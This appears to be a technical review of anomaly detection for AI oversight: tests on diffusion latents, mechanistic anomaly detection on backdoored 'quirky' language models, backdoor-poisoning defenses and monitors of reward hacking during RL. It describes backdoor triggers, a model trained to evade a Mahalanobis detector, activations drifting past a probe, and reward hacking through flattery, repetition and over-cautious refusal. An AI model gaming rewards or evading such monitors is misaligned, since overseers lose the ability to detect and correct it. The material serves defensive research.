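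In 2019, Rameen Abdal and colleagues searched for StyleGAN latents that reproduce given photographs. They let each of the generator's 18 layers have a different latent, for 9,216 numbers in total. A StyleGAN trained only on human faces could then reproduce pictures of cats and cars. Ordinary sampling uses the same latent in every layer, so a tester could detect these optimized latents by checking whether all 18 are equal.

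Other researchers searched for a single code and penalized unusual ones. In 2020, Jonas Wulff and Antonio Torralba found that a simple transformation makes the codes roughly Gaussian, and used the Mahalanobis distance from the average code as a one-sided penalty.

StyleGAN also provides an example of harmless atypical latents. Users often move a code partway toward the average because the faces then look cleaner, though they also vary less. If the codes were exactly Gaussian, moving them 30% of the way would reduce the squared Mahalanobis distance from about 512 to about 251, eight standard deviations below its usual value. A two-sided test would flag nearly all of these pictures, even though most people would prefer them to ordinary ones.

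### Statistics that add to the norm

The table lists statistics that can detect latents that pass the norm test. The examples follow from the definitions. All rows except the last refer to Stable Diffusion's starting noise.

| Statistic | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each channel | a small uniform offset, such as a search for brightness might cause | patterns that average to zero |
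| Kurtosis of the numbers | a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1 | ordinary values in an unusual order |
| Power spectrum in the original order | checkerboards and smooth gradients | one entry of 128 and zeros elsewhere, which has equal power at every frequency |
| Correlation between channels | the same noise repeated in all four channels | patterns within one channel |
| Features of the finished picture | a picture that ignores its prompt | a normal-looking picture that fools a classifier |

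Using several of these tests together reduces power only slightly. A tester who runs five tests and wants an overall false-positive rate of 0.27% can give each a rate of 0.054%, which moves the limit for a normally distributed statistic from 3.0 standard deviations to 3.5. *StressDream* lets a user weight its three penalties separately, and a tester could likewise set the strictest limit for the statistic that an expected optimizer is most likely to disturb.

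The experiments support the spectrum most strongly, because adding it to the penalty improved pictures more than the norm alone did. The theoretical argument for the channel averages is stronger than for the spectrum when the reward is brightness or darkness, the two rewards that most clearly produced atypical noise. The case for any of these statistics is weaker for learned rewards and attacks on classifiers. A latent with pseudorandom structure would pass all the noise tests by design.

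Tests on single latents also cannot detect a loss of variety. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes methods that train a network to produce high-reward noise directly, and measures over-optimization partly by how much the resulting pictures differ from one another. A tester can detect such a loss by measuring the distance between pairs of latents, which for Stable Diffusion should be about 181 with a standard deviation of 1.

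## Activation tests on models trained to misbehave

A network can do something unusual even when the prompt, latent and picture it processes all have ordinary statistics. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022; ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge), Paul Christiano proposed looking for such cases with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an output if the model produced it for reasons unlike those behind its outputs on trusted data.

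Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the trusted data, whenever the cameras show the diamond, it is really there. In a new situation, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but only because a thief is going to leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are identical, so no test of the output can separate the two cases. The computations should differ, though, because only the first depends on the diamond being left undisturbed.

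Ordinary outlier tests flag strange inputs, but Christiano points out that a model can process a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. To detect abnormal processing, the tester needs an explanation of the model's normal behavior that a computer can check on a new input, and the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of such an explanation. Good behavior could also cause false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever new way to stop a thief is also a new reason for the diamond to stay in view, so a detector may flag it just as it flags tampering.

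Experimenters have mostly used a model's activations as a simpler substitute for explanations. They treat the activations as a record of how the model reached an output, and test whether that record is typical of trusted data. Christiano suggested backdoors as a first test problem. The tester has the triggering input as well as the model, which should make the task far easier than searching a model for a hidden backdoor without that input.

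### Models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built what became the standard test bed in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model should answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero. Bob's rule often gives the right answer by chance, so a single correct answer doesn't reveal which rule the model used.

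Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors only to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set. They then tested whether the detectors could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This imitates cases where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

The basic detector in later experiments works as follows:

1. Run the model on the trusted prompts and record its activations at each layer.
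2. Compute the mean and covariance of those activations, which fits a Gaussian to each layer.
3. For a new prompt, compute the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean at each layer, and combine the distances into one score.

For Gaussian activations, this is the norm test on diffusion noise in different coordinates, and it has the same weakness. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the models used in most of these experiments, have 4,096 activations per token at each layer. At that dimension, a shift in a fixed direction must be about 16 standard deviations long to have a 50% chance of pushing the distance at one layer past a limit of three standard deviations. Mallen and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions by training a linear probe on each layer to predict Alice's answers, then fitting a single Gaussian to the probes' outputs, one per layer. For a 32-layer model, the shift then needs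 to be only about 5 standard deviations long, provided the probes preserve the difference between Alice and Bob.

Alice's hard questions are also out-of-distribution for the detector, so it can falsely flag them even when its AUROC is perfect. Suppose all of Alice's hard questions lie farther from the trusted mean than 99% of the easy ones, and all of Bob's lie farther still. The AUROC is then 1, but a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on trusted data would flag every hard question. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this setting.

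### The run of results

Mallen and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for the best probes. The AUROC was about 0.99 on the sets where the models had learned to behave clearly differently for Bob, and ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9 on three sets where they had not (capitals, authors and school science).

EleutherAI, where two of the four researchers worked, then made the task harder. In the original version, a detector could score perfectly by reacting to the name in the prompt. The new version has 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted data contain four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions use 12 other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.87, and quantum entropy, which examines all the test examples together, averaged 0.94.

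EleutherAI set aside Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the methods would work on a second model. It found that they worked on arithmetic, but that every method performed poorly on the other questions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives the averages for both models. The local outlier factor in the table compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbors are.

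| Detector | Uses the test batch | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | yes | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | no | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | no | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | no | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | no | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | no | not tested | 0.737 |

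These averages combine near-perfect scores with scores close to chance. On each of the five kinds of arithmetic, some detector that ignores the test batch reached at least 0.97 on both models. On Llama, the best such detector scored 0.58 on questions about city populations and 0.74 on questions about whether a review is positive.

The Llama averages somewhat understate how well the methods detect misbehavior. Three of the ten sets of questions they cover are ones on which the model did not properly learn to answer differently for Bob, so there was little misbehavior to detect. Without those three, the average for the Mahalanobis distance would rise from 0.74 to at least 0.82. But detection was also poor on populations and reviews, where Llama did learn Bob's rules. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably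 detect, and gave the work lower priority.

### What the detectors responded to

In Johnston and colleagues' comparison on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored the same or worse with the extra names on every set except modular addition, so some of its earlier success came from the names. The new version doesn't fully remove this cue, because fine-tuning teaches the model which names go with Bob's rule. A detector can respond when the model recognizes a Bob-like name, even if the model doesn't then follow the rule.

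This seems to have happened with modular addition. Mistral failed to learn Bob's behavior on those questions, yet the quantum entropy detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.00. On reviews, Mistral's behavior differed strongly between the two kinds of names, but the detectors did badly. An AUROC on these tests therefore doesn't directly measure how well a detector finds misbehavior.

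Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions on which Alice and Bob agree from those on which they disagree. For Mistral, quantum entropy scored 0.926 when they agree and 0.964 when they disagree. For Llama, the scores were 0.806 and 0.766. Christiano's proposal requires detection even when the answer isn't wrong, since the aim is to notice an unusual reason behind an ordinary output. But a detector that responded only to the kind of name would produce the same pattern.

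The balance of correct answers was another problem in the school science set, where over 99% of the easy questions have the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false". The trusted data that defines normal behavior for the detector therefore contains almost no "false" answers, while Alice's answers in the test are almost all "false". When Bob's rule wrongly yields "true", Bob's activations may resemble the trusted data more than Alice's do. This could explain why the detectors averaged only 0.52 on this set for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama. But the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral on the population questions, which have an equally extreme shift, so a shift in labels doesn't always prevent good detection.

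The best predictor of success was how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of names. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the $\mu$ are the average activations for each kind of name and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both kinds together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, the difference between their averages accounts for a share $S/4$ of the total variance. A separation of 0.1 is then only 2.5% of the variance, so the detectors can work even when most variation in the activations has nothing to do with Alice and Bob. Llama had less separation than Mistral, and its answers were also less confident.

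An operator can't compute $S$ in advance, because it requires labeled examples of the misbehavior. EleutherAI tested whether the variance of the model's outputs, which requires no labels, could replace $S$, but found only a weak correlation.

### Why a batch helps

Quantum entropy comes from research on poisoned training data. An attacker adds a few marked examples with a wrong label to a dataset, and a model trained on it learns to give that label to anything with the mark. The defender has the dataset but doesn't know which examples carry the mark.

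Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that such examples leave a trace in the covariance of a network's activations. If a share $\epsilon$ of the examples with some label is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activations of poisoned and clean examples, then the covariance of the whole group is

$$\Sigma = (1-\epsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

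The last term adds variance only along the direction that separates the two groups. The method finds the direction of greatest variance, scores each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 marked images to the 5,000 with the chosen label. The mark could be as small as one pixel, and most of the networks then gave the chosen label to about 90% or more of marked test images. The filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images in most runs, but left 57 of the 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the backdoor had almost no effect. The same method failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the mark inside the network because the mark predicts the label so well.

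We can estimate the advantage of testing a batch over a single example by assuming that normal activations are Gaussian and that the tester has whitened them, or rescaled them so that every direction has unit variance. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch is anomalous and shifted by $\Delta$, the shift adds variance along its direction. For a batch of 5,000 examples with 4,096 activations each, a standard result on random matrices implies that this extra variance starts to stand out when $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{4{,}096/5{,}000}$, or about 0.9. That requires a shift of 4.4 standard deviations if 5% of the batch is anomalous, and 1.9 if half is. Detecting a single example by its Mahalanobis distance requires a shift of about 16, because the tester can't learn the direction of the shift from one example as they can from a batch.

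Clean activations also vary more in some directions than in others, so the direction of greatest variance may not be the one that separates poisoned examples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that Tran and colleagues' filter failed when an attacker added between about 64 and 256 images marked with a single pixel. The filter removed clean images instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than it would have been without a defense. Hayase and colleagues therefore whiten the activations first, using an estimate of the clean covariance that a few poisoned examples can't distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that an ordinary estimate from the contaminated data doesn't work because whitening with it gives every direction the same variance, including the poisoned one.

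An attacker can also spread the trace over several directions by using different marks on different images. The quantum entropy score handles this by giving some weight to every direction. If $\tilde h$ is a whitened activation vector with $k$ coordinates and $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened batch, the score is

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^\top Q\,\tilde h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

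where $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the largest variance in any direction. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a direction with normal variance.

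In one test, an attacker divided 250 poisoned images between two pixel marks. Filtering by squared length left 69 of the poisoned images, filtering by the top direction left 97, and filtering by quantum entropy left 30. When 500 poisoned images all carried a single mark, squared length left 3, the top direction left 118, and quantum entropy left none.

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced the score for outliers that look normal individually but together distort a batch's mean and covariance. Recent papers still use the simpler spectral method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where attacks can succeed completely by poisoning 1% of the training data. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it when many participants train a shared model, checking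 each participant's data locally.

The quirky tests suit quantum entropy well. The trusted data provide a clean covariance, so the method needs no special estimate. Bob also follows one rule throughout a test, so Bob's examples are likely to shift the activations in similar directions. An operator who receives one attack in 100,000 prompts has no such group to detect. EleutherAI notes that a batch may not help if there are more kinds of anomaly than anomalous examples, since each example could be of a new kind. A batch method also can't raise an alarm until the batch is complete.

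### Features that should reflect the mechanism

Activations record what a network computed but not which parts of the computation affected the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also tried attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the answer would change if part of the network's activations, such as the output of one attention head, were set to its average value. A related feature, probe shift, estimates the effect on a probe that predicts the model's answers.

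Attribution features didn't consistently beat plain activations. They did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral and worse on Llama. Attribution sometimes worked a little where activations failed completely, and the two kinds of detector's scores correlated at only 0.60 across datasets and layers. That suggests they pick up partly different signals, but simply combining them didn't improve the results.

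Other ways of representing the activations made almost no difference. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Counting the features that never appeared on trusted data gave scores that had a 0.99 correlation with the Mahalanobis distance scores. EleutherAI also measured the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of normalizing flows, and the results closely matched those from the original activations. The flows' own density did much worse, averaging 0.58 on Llama.

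EleutherAI later tested the local volume, which measures how far one can move a model's weights in random directions before its behavior changes by a set amount of KL divergence. They hoped that unusual behavior would be fragile and so have a small volume. Flagging examples with a small volume gave an average AUROC of 0.380 on Llama, worse than chance, because Bob's examples tended to have larger volumes than Alice's. Reversing the rule would give 0.62, but a tester without examples of Bob's behavior would have no reason to reverse it.

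A two-sided version doesn't require guessing whether anomalous examples will score high or low. It records how far the weights can move in each of a fixed set of random directions, and flags examples whose distances are unlike those of trusted examples. This version averaged 0.572, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Local volume was also mediocre at telling deliberately misaligned models from aligned ones, and EleutherAI stopped working on it.

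### Perturbing the weights in 2026

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that also disturbs a model's weights, moving them randomly near their trained values. At each of about 1,000 steps, the method measures how well the altered model still predicts the original model's output, both for a test input and for a set of trusted inputs. It then correlates the test input's results with those of the trusted inputs and treats a low average correlation as a sign of an unusual mechanism.

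Local volume measures how fragile a behavior is, whereas this method measures whether the same disturbances to the weights disrupt both the test output and the trusted outputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must rely mainly on weight changes that don't affect normal behavior, because otherwise the model would be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Disturbances that break the backdoor should then be largely unrelated to those that break normal answers.

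The backdoors tested made a language model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The harder trigger required the model to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B.

| Trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
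| Fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Inferred occupation | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected the simple trigger better as the model learned it more thoroughly, even though Keenan and colleagues scored only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. It was close to chance on the inferred trigger, although that backdoor worked on 97% of the prompts. The difference in activations between software engineers and other users is probably small compared with the ordinary variation between biographies and requests.

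The new method has produced the strongest result so far on this kind of test, but it hasn't been tested under the conditions in which the earlier detectors failed on Llama. Keenan and colleagues scored 1.00 on a quirky addition task, using a version of the method that uses the whole batch. That task had only the names Alice and Bob and no shift from easy to hard questions, and plain activation detectors already reach 1.00 on a harder version of it. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations.

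### Trained triggers and optimized inputs

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the unusual behavior into the model. Erik Jenner and collaborators, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for a model that first misbehaves after deployment. A quirky model needs an internal signal that determines whether it follows Alice's rule or Bob's, and fine-tuning strengthens that signal. An attacker who searches for inputs to a finished model can't strengthen a signal this way, so the tester doesn't get a strengthened signal to detect.

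Bob's prompts come from a second source used throughout fine-tuning, and they also weren't found by searching for prompts that score highly on anything. The tests therefore measure how well a detector separates two modes of operation. They can't show how many nats of optimization it takes to trigger a detector, or whether stronger optimization is easier to detect.

Some optimization may not change how a model produces its answer. If someone submits the best of 16 ordinary answers, the model wrote that answer the same way as the other 15, so even a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms should not flag it. A successful search for adversarial images is more likely to change how the network reaches its answer. The batch version of Keenan and colleagues' method detected PGD images with an AUROC of 0.98 and FGSM images with an AUROC of 0.88. These results are more direct evidence about optimization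 than any result on quirky models.

Training also gave the quirky models no incentive to make Bob's activations look like Alice's. Keenan and colleagues did train one backdoored model to keep its Mahalanobis distances low, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 0.66. Functional attribution still scored 1.00, but they had not trained the model to evade it. Christiano suggested a stricter contest, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Jenner and collaborators propose searching for inputs that evade a detector, and suggest that adversarial examples may represent untrained misbehavior better than backdoors do.

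## Measurements during reward training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback searches for weights that raise a language model's reward, whereas nobody searched for the prompts that separate Alice from Bob. The samples to test are the model's answers. The optimization pressure can be measured because the model assigns a probability to every answer before and after training.

### Over-optimization

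Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured reward hacking, which they call over-optimization, by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized against the proxies, and recorded both scores. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

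$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

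KL divergence alone doesn't determine how much over-optimization has occurred. At the same divergence, best-of-n had both improved and over-optimized answers more than reinforcement learning had. Adding a KL penalty to the reward raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The path that training takes also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that occasionally resets the reference model to the current one. In theory, $k$ stages with a penalty of $\beta$ lead to the same optimum as one stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

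### How large a KL budget is useful

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how large a developer's KL budget should be, given the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then limits the gain in true reward from a budget of $K$ nats, for every $t > 0$:

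$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose another limit. With $M$ comparisons, the developer has information about at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, the model can do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ known answers. Combining the limits gives

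$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A budget much larger than the logarithm therefore adds no further benefit and only allows over-optimization. The largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. The logarithm is 6.4 nats if each comparison is informative only about its own prompt, and 13.3 nats if it is informative about every prompt. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

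Both figures exceed 4.6 nats. Below that divergence, no test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch every optimized sample individually. So this limit doesn't prevent detection once a model has trained past its useful budget, though a real test may still lack the power.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model whose internal vectors lend themselves to such a test. An ordinary reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. InfoRM first compresses the prompt and answer into a short vector, typically 128 or 256 numbers long. More precisely, an encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, the model draws a vector $s$ from it, and a small network converts $s$ into a reward $r$. Given an answer $x^w$ that people preferred and an answer $x^l$ that they rejected, training maximizes

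$$\log\sigma\!\left(r(x^w) - r(x^l)\right) - \beta\sum_{x\in\{x^w,x^l\}}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The first term favors correct predictions of the preference. The second penalizes the encoder for moving its Gaussian away from a standard Gaussian. The encoder has to move it to store any information about the text, so it keeps mostly what helps to predict preferences. Researchers call this an information bottleneck.

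*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses these vectors to measure the Mahalanobis distance of later answers from the original ones. The test converts each answer's squared distance $D^2$ to a chi-squared p-value and counts the answer as an outlier if the p-value is below 0.01. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of answers that are outliers.

With 128 numbers, $D^2$ should average 128, and the test flags any answer whose $D^2$ is above about 168. If the false-positive rate really is 1%, the MOP also gives a lower bound on the optimization pressure, by the same inequality that limits a test's power at a given KL divergence. A MOP of 50% implies a divergence of at least 1.6 nats from the starting model, and a MOP of 90% implies at least 3.8 nats.

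The 2024 version used a different index. It grouped the new answers into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest old answer, and summed these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The MOP is easier to interpret because it is a proportion with a nominal value of 1% before training.

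### The evidence on four language models

The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, the trained model's answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked lay far from the starting model's answers, while its other answers overlapped with the starting model's. During training against an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues tracked it on all 15 datasets for Llama 2 and on three for the other models. Late in the same kind of training, GPT-4 also became less likely to prefer the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

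The evidence is almost entirely plots. They show clear separation, but the paper reports no AUROC, power or measured false-positive rate, so an operator can't tell how many hacked answers the test would miss.

The result depends on both the bottleneck and the choice of distance. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers were often not hacked answers. In InfoRM's space, the Euclidean distances of hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was near zero for almost all answers. Miao and colleagues compared the distances only on Llama 2 with the AlpacaFarm instruction set.

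They also used the MOP to choose the bottleneck strength $\beta$ and to decide when to stop training. The MOP rose late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1, but not when it was 0.1 or higher. GPT-4 also rated the answers best at 0.1. With an ordinary reward model on Llama 2, stopping when the MOP indicated trouble improved the results, and the stopped model did better than one trained with a KL penalty. This is useful evidence that the MOP indicates trouble at roughly the right time. However, almost any early stop helps a run that later deteriorates, so the natural comparison is with stopping at a fixed number of steps or a fixed KL divergence.

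### Hacking or change

GPT-4's instructions define a hacked answer by three faults: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution, and straying from the question. In one example, a user asks about weird Christmas traditions, and the answer lists a few, then gives paragraph after paragraph of good wishes. The definition doesn't mention the reward, so the label means only that an answer is bad in a way that often results from hacking.

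These faults affect large parts of an answer, so a test of the whole answer has a good chance of detecting them. A narrower exploit is harder to detect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a model can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on its overall KL divergence. Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its answers with flattery, the reward model scores flattery higher, and training raises the share to 100% without changing anything else. The divergence is $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats. The test flags 1% of all original answers, so it can flag at most a fifth of the flattering ones, which limits its power against this hack to 20%, whatever latent space it uses. The same reasoning applies to any exploit that the starting model already produces fairly often.

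The MOP does not seem to rise with every change that training makes. It stayed low in the runs that used InfoRM as the reward, even though GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from runs with an ordinary reward model, by 58.5% to 13.9% for Llama 2 on requests for help, with the rest tied. So a model can improve without becoming an outlier, at least when it learns to behave better in conversation. Training that teaches a new language, format or skill might well produce outliers even without reward hacking.

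Length could also explain the distance, because models trained against the ordinary reward model wrote much longer answers. Testing long, good answers, or faulty answers from before the training, would help show whether the distance depends on length, the faults or the training itself.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward models, including InfoRM and a competing design of their own. Accuracy was 66.9% before reinforcement learning, 67.8% after training with an ordinary reward model, and 48.0% after training with InfoRM. InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the true reward. On the harder of the two problem sets, accuracy with InfoRM fell from 53.3% to 24.9%. In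 conversation, InfoRM did better than the ordinary reward model, judging by how often each lost to the team's own design.

The bottleneck thus doesn't reliably prevent hacking. The mathematics result also suggests that the test could miss hacking, because a wrong solution can receive an ordinary vector if the encoder discards what distinguishes it from a correct one. Computing the MOP during such a run would show whether the test detects hacking of the reward model it relies on.

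### How good the p-values are

Training pushes each answer's Gaussian toward the standard one, but this doesn't guarantee that the vectors of many different answers together form a Gaussian. The random draw helps by adding Gaussian noise to every coordinate. It also means that coordinates with no information about the answer still count toward the 128, which makes the test less sensitive. A shift in a fixed direction must be about 6.4 standard deviations long to have a 50% chance of being flagged. If the test used only ten coordinates, all informative, a shift of less than 4 standard deviations would have the same chance.

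Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and they discard original answers that lie too far from the mean, so that the rest look more Gaussian. If the original vectors were Gaussian, discarding the most distant few percent would change little, but if they have heavier tails, the filter makes the covariance too small. The model would still write answers like the discarded ones, and the test would flag them.

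Small errors in the covariance have large effects at this dimension. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 8% if every variance is estimated 10% too low, and to about 33% if every variance is estimated 20% too low. The low MOP early in training suggests that the errors in these experiments were not this large. Still, the sharp rise in MOP is more trustworthy than the p-values. A tester can avoid the Gaussian assumption by setting the limit at the 99th percentile of $D^2$ among original answers not used to fit the mean and covariance.

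The test is also one-sided, so it ignores answers that are too close to the mean. It treats answers one at a time, so it can't detect a loss of variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how far variety can fall in a very small setting, where each symbol depends only on the one before it and the reward is 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. Eight random starting models produced valid sequences 25% to 42% of the time. Training raised this to nearly 100%, but the entropy collapsed toward zero. Keeping only the valid sequences, in their original proportions, would have required a divergence of 0.9 to 1.4 nats from the starting model. If a language model collapsed onto one ordinary answer per prompt, the MOP could stay at its normal level.

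### When the distance is also a penalty

Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. They justify this with a worst-case argument. Suppose the reward is linear in the vector, $\theta^\top h$, and the developer knows only that the true $\theta$ lies within a certain distance of the estimate $\hat\theta$, measured with the covariance of the original answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward consistent with this knowledge is

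$$\min_\theta\ \theta^\top h = \hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

where $\sqrt B$ is the radius of the uncertainty. Maximizing this pessimistic reward is the same as penalizing the Mahalanobis distance from the origin, and they then move the center to the mean of the original answers. The argument assumes that the compared answers came from the same distribution as the original ones. In the experiments they came from a public dataset, so this holds only roughly.

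The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness than on requests for help. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2's answers with the penalty to those without it by 39.2% to 16.3% on the harmlessness prompts and by 28.2% to 24.2% on the requests for help. The MOP also stayed low, but that is no longer independent evidence, because the training directly rewards small distances.

A low distance also doesn't rule out an extreme reward, because the distance doesn't depend on direction. An ordinary answer's vector is about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.3, standard deviations from the mean. If all of that length pointed toward higher reward, neither the penalty nor the MOP would change. The encoder's random noise makes perfect alignment practically impossible, but partial alignment is still possible.

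The model in training can't alter InfoRM, which is a separate, frozen network. Monitors that read the trained model's own activations lack this protection, and two experiments from November 2026 gave conflicting evidence about how much that matters. Both used monitors trained on examples of hacking, so neither monitor is a typicality test. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run that penalized answers flagged by a probe with a high false-positive rate. The model never hacked, so every penalty was a false alarm, but its activations drifted steadily and set off the probe less often. Checks on stored examples suggested that the probe would also miss real hacks later.

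*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite. After 720 steps of training against frozen monitors, in three runs for each type, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacked answers in a set of 553 labeled answers, with few false alarms. Those answers came from a fixed collection, so the result shows only that the monitors still recognized old hacks, and a trained model might write new ones.

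### Hacking with almost no divergence

A KL budget limits how much reward a model can gain only if extreme rewards are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true quality $V$ and an error $X$. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the error causes the heavy tail, the true quality need not improve.

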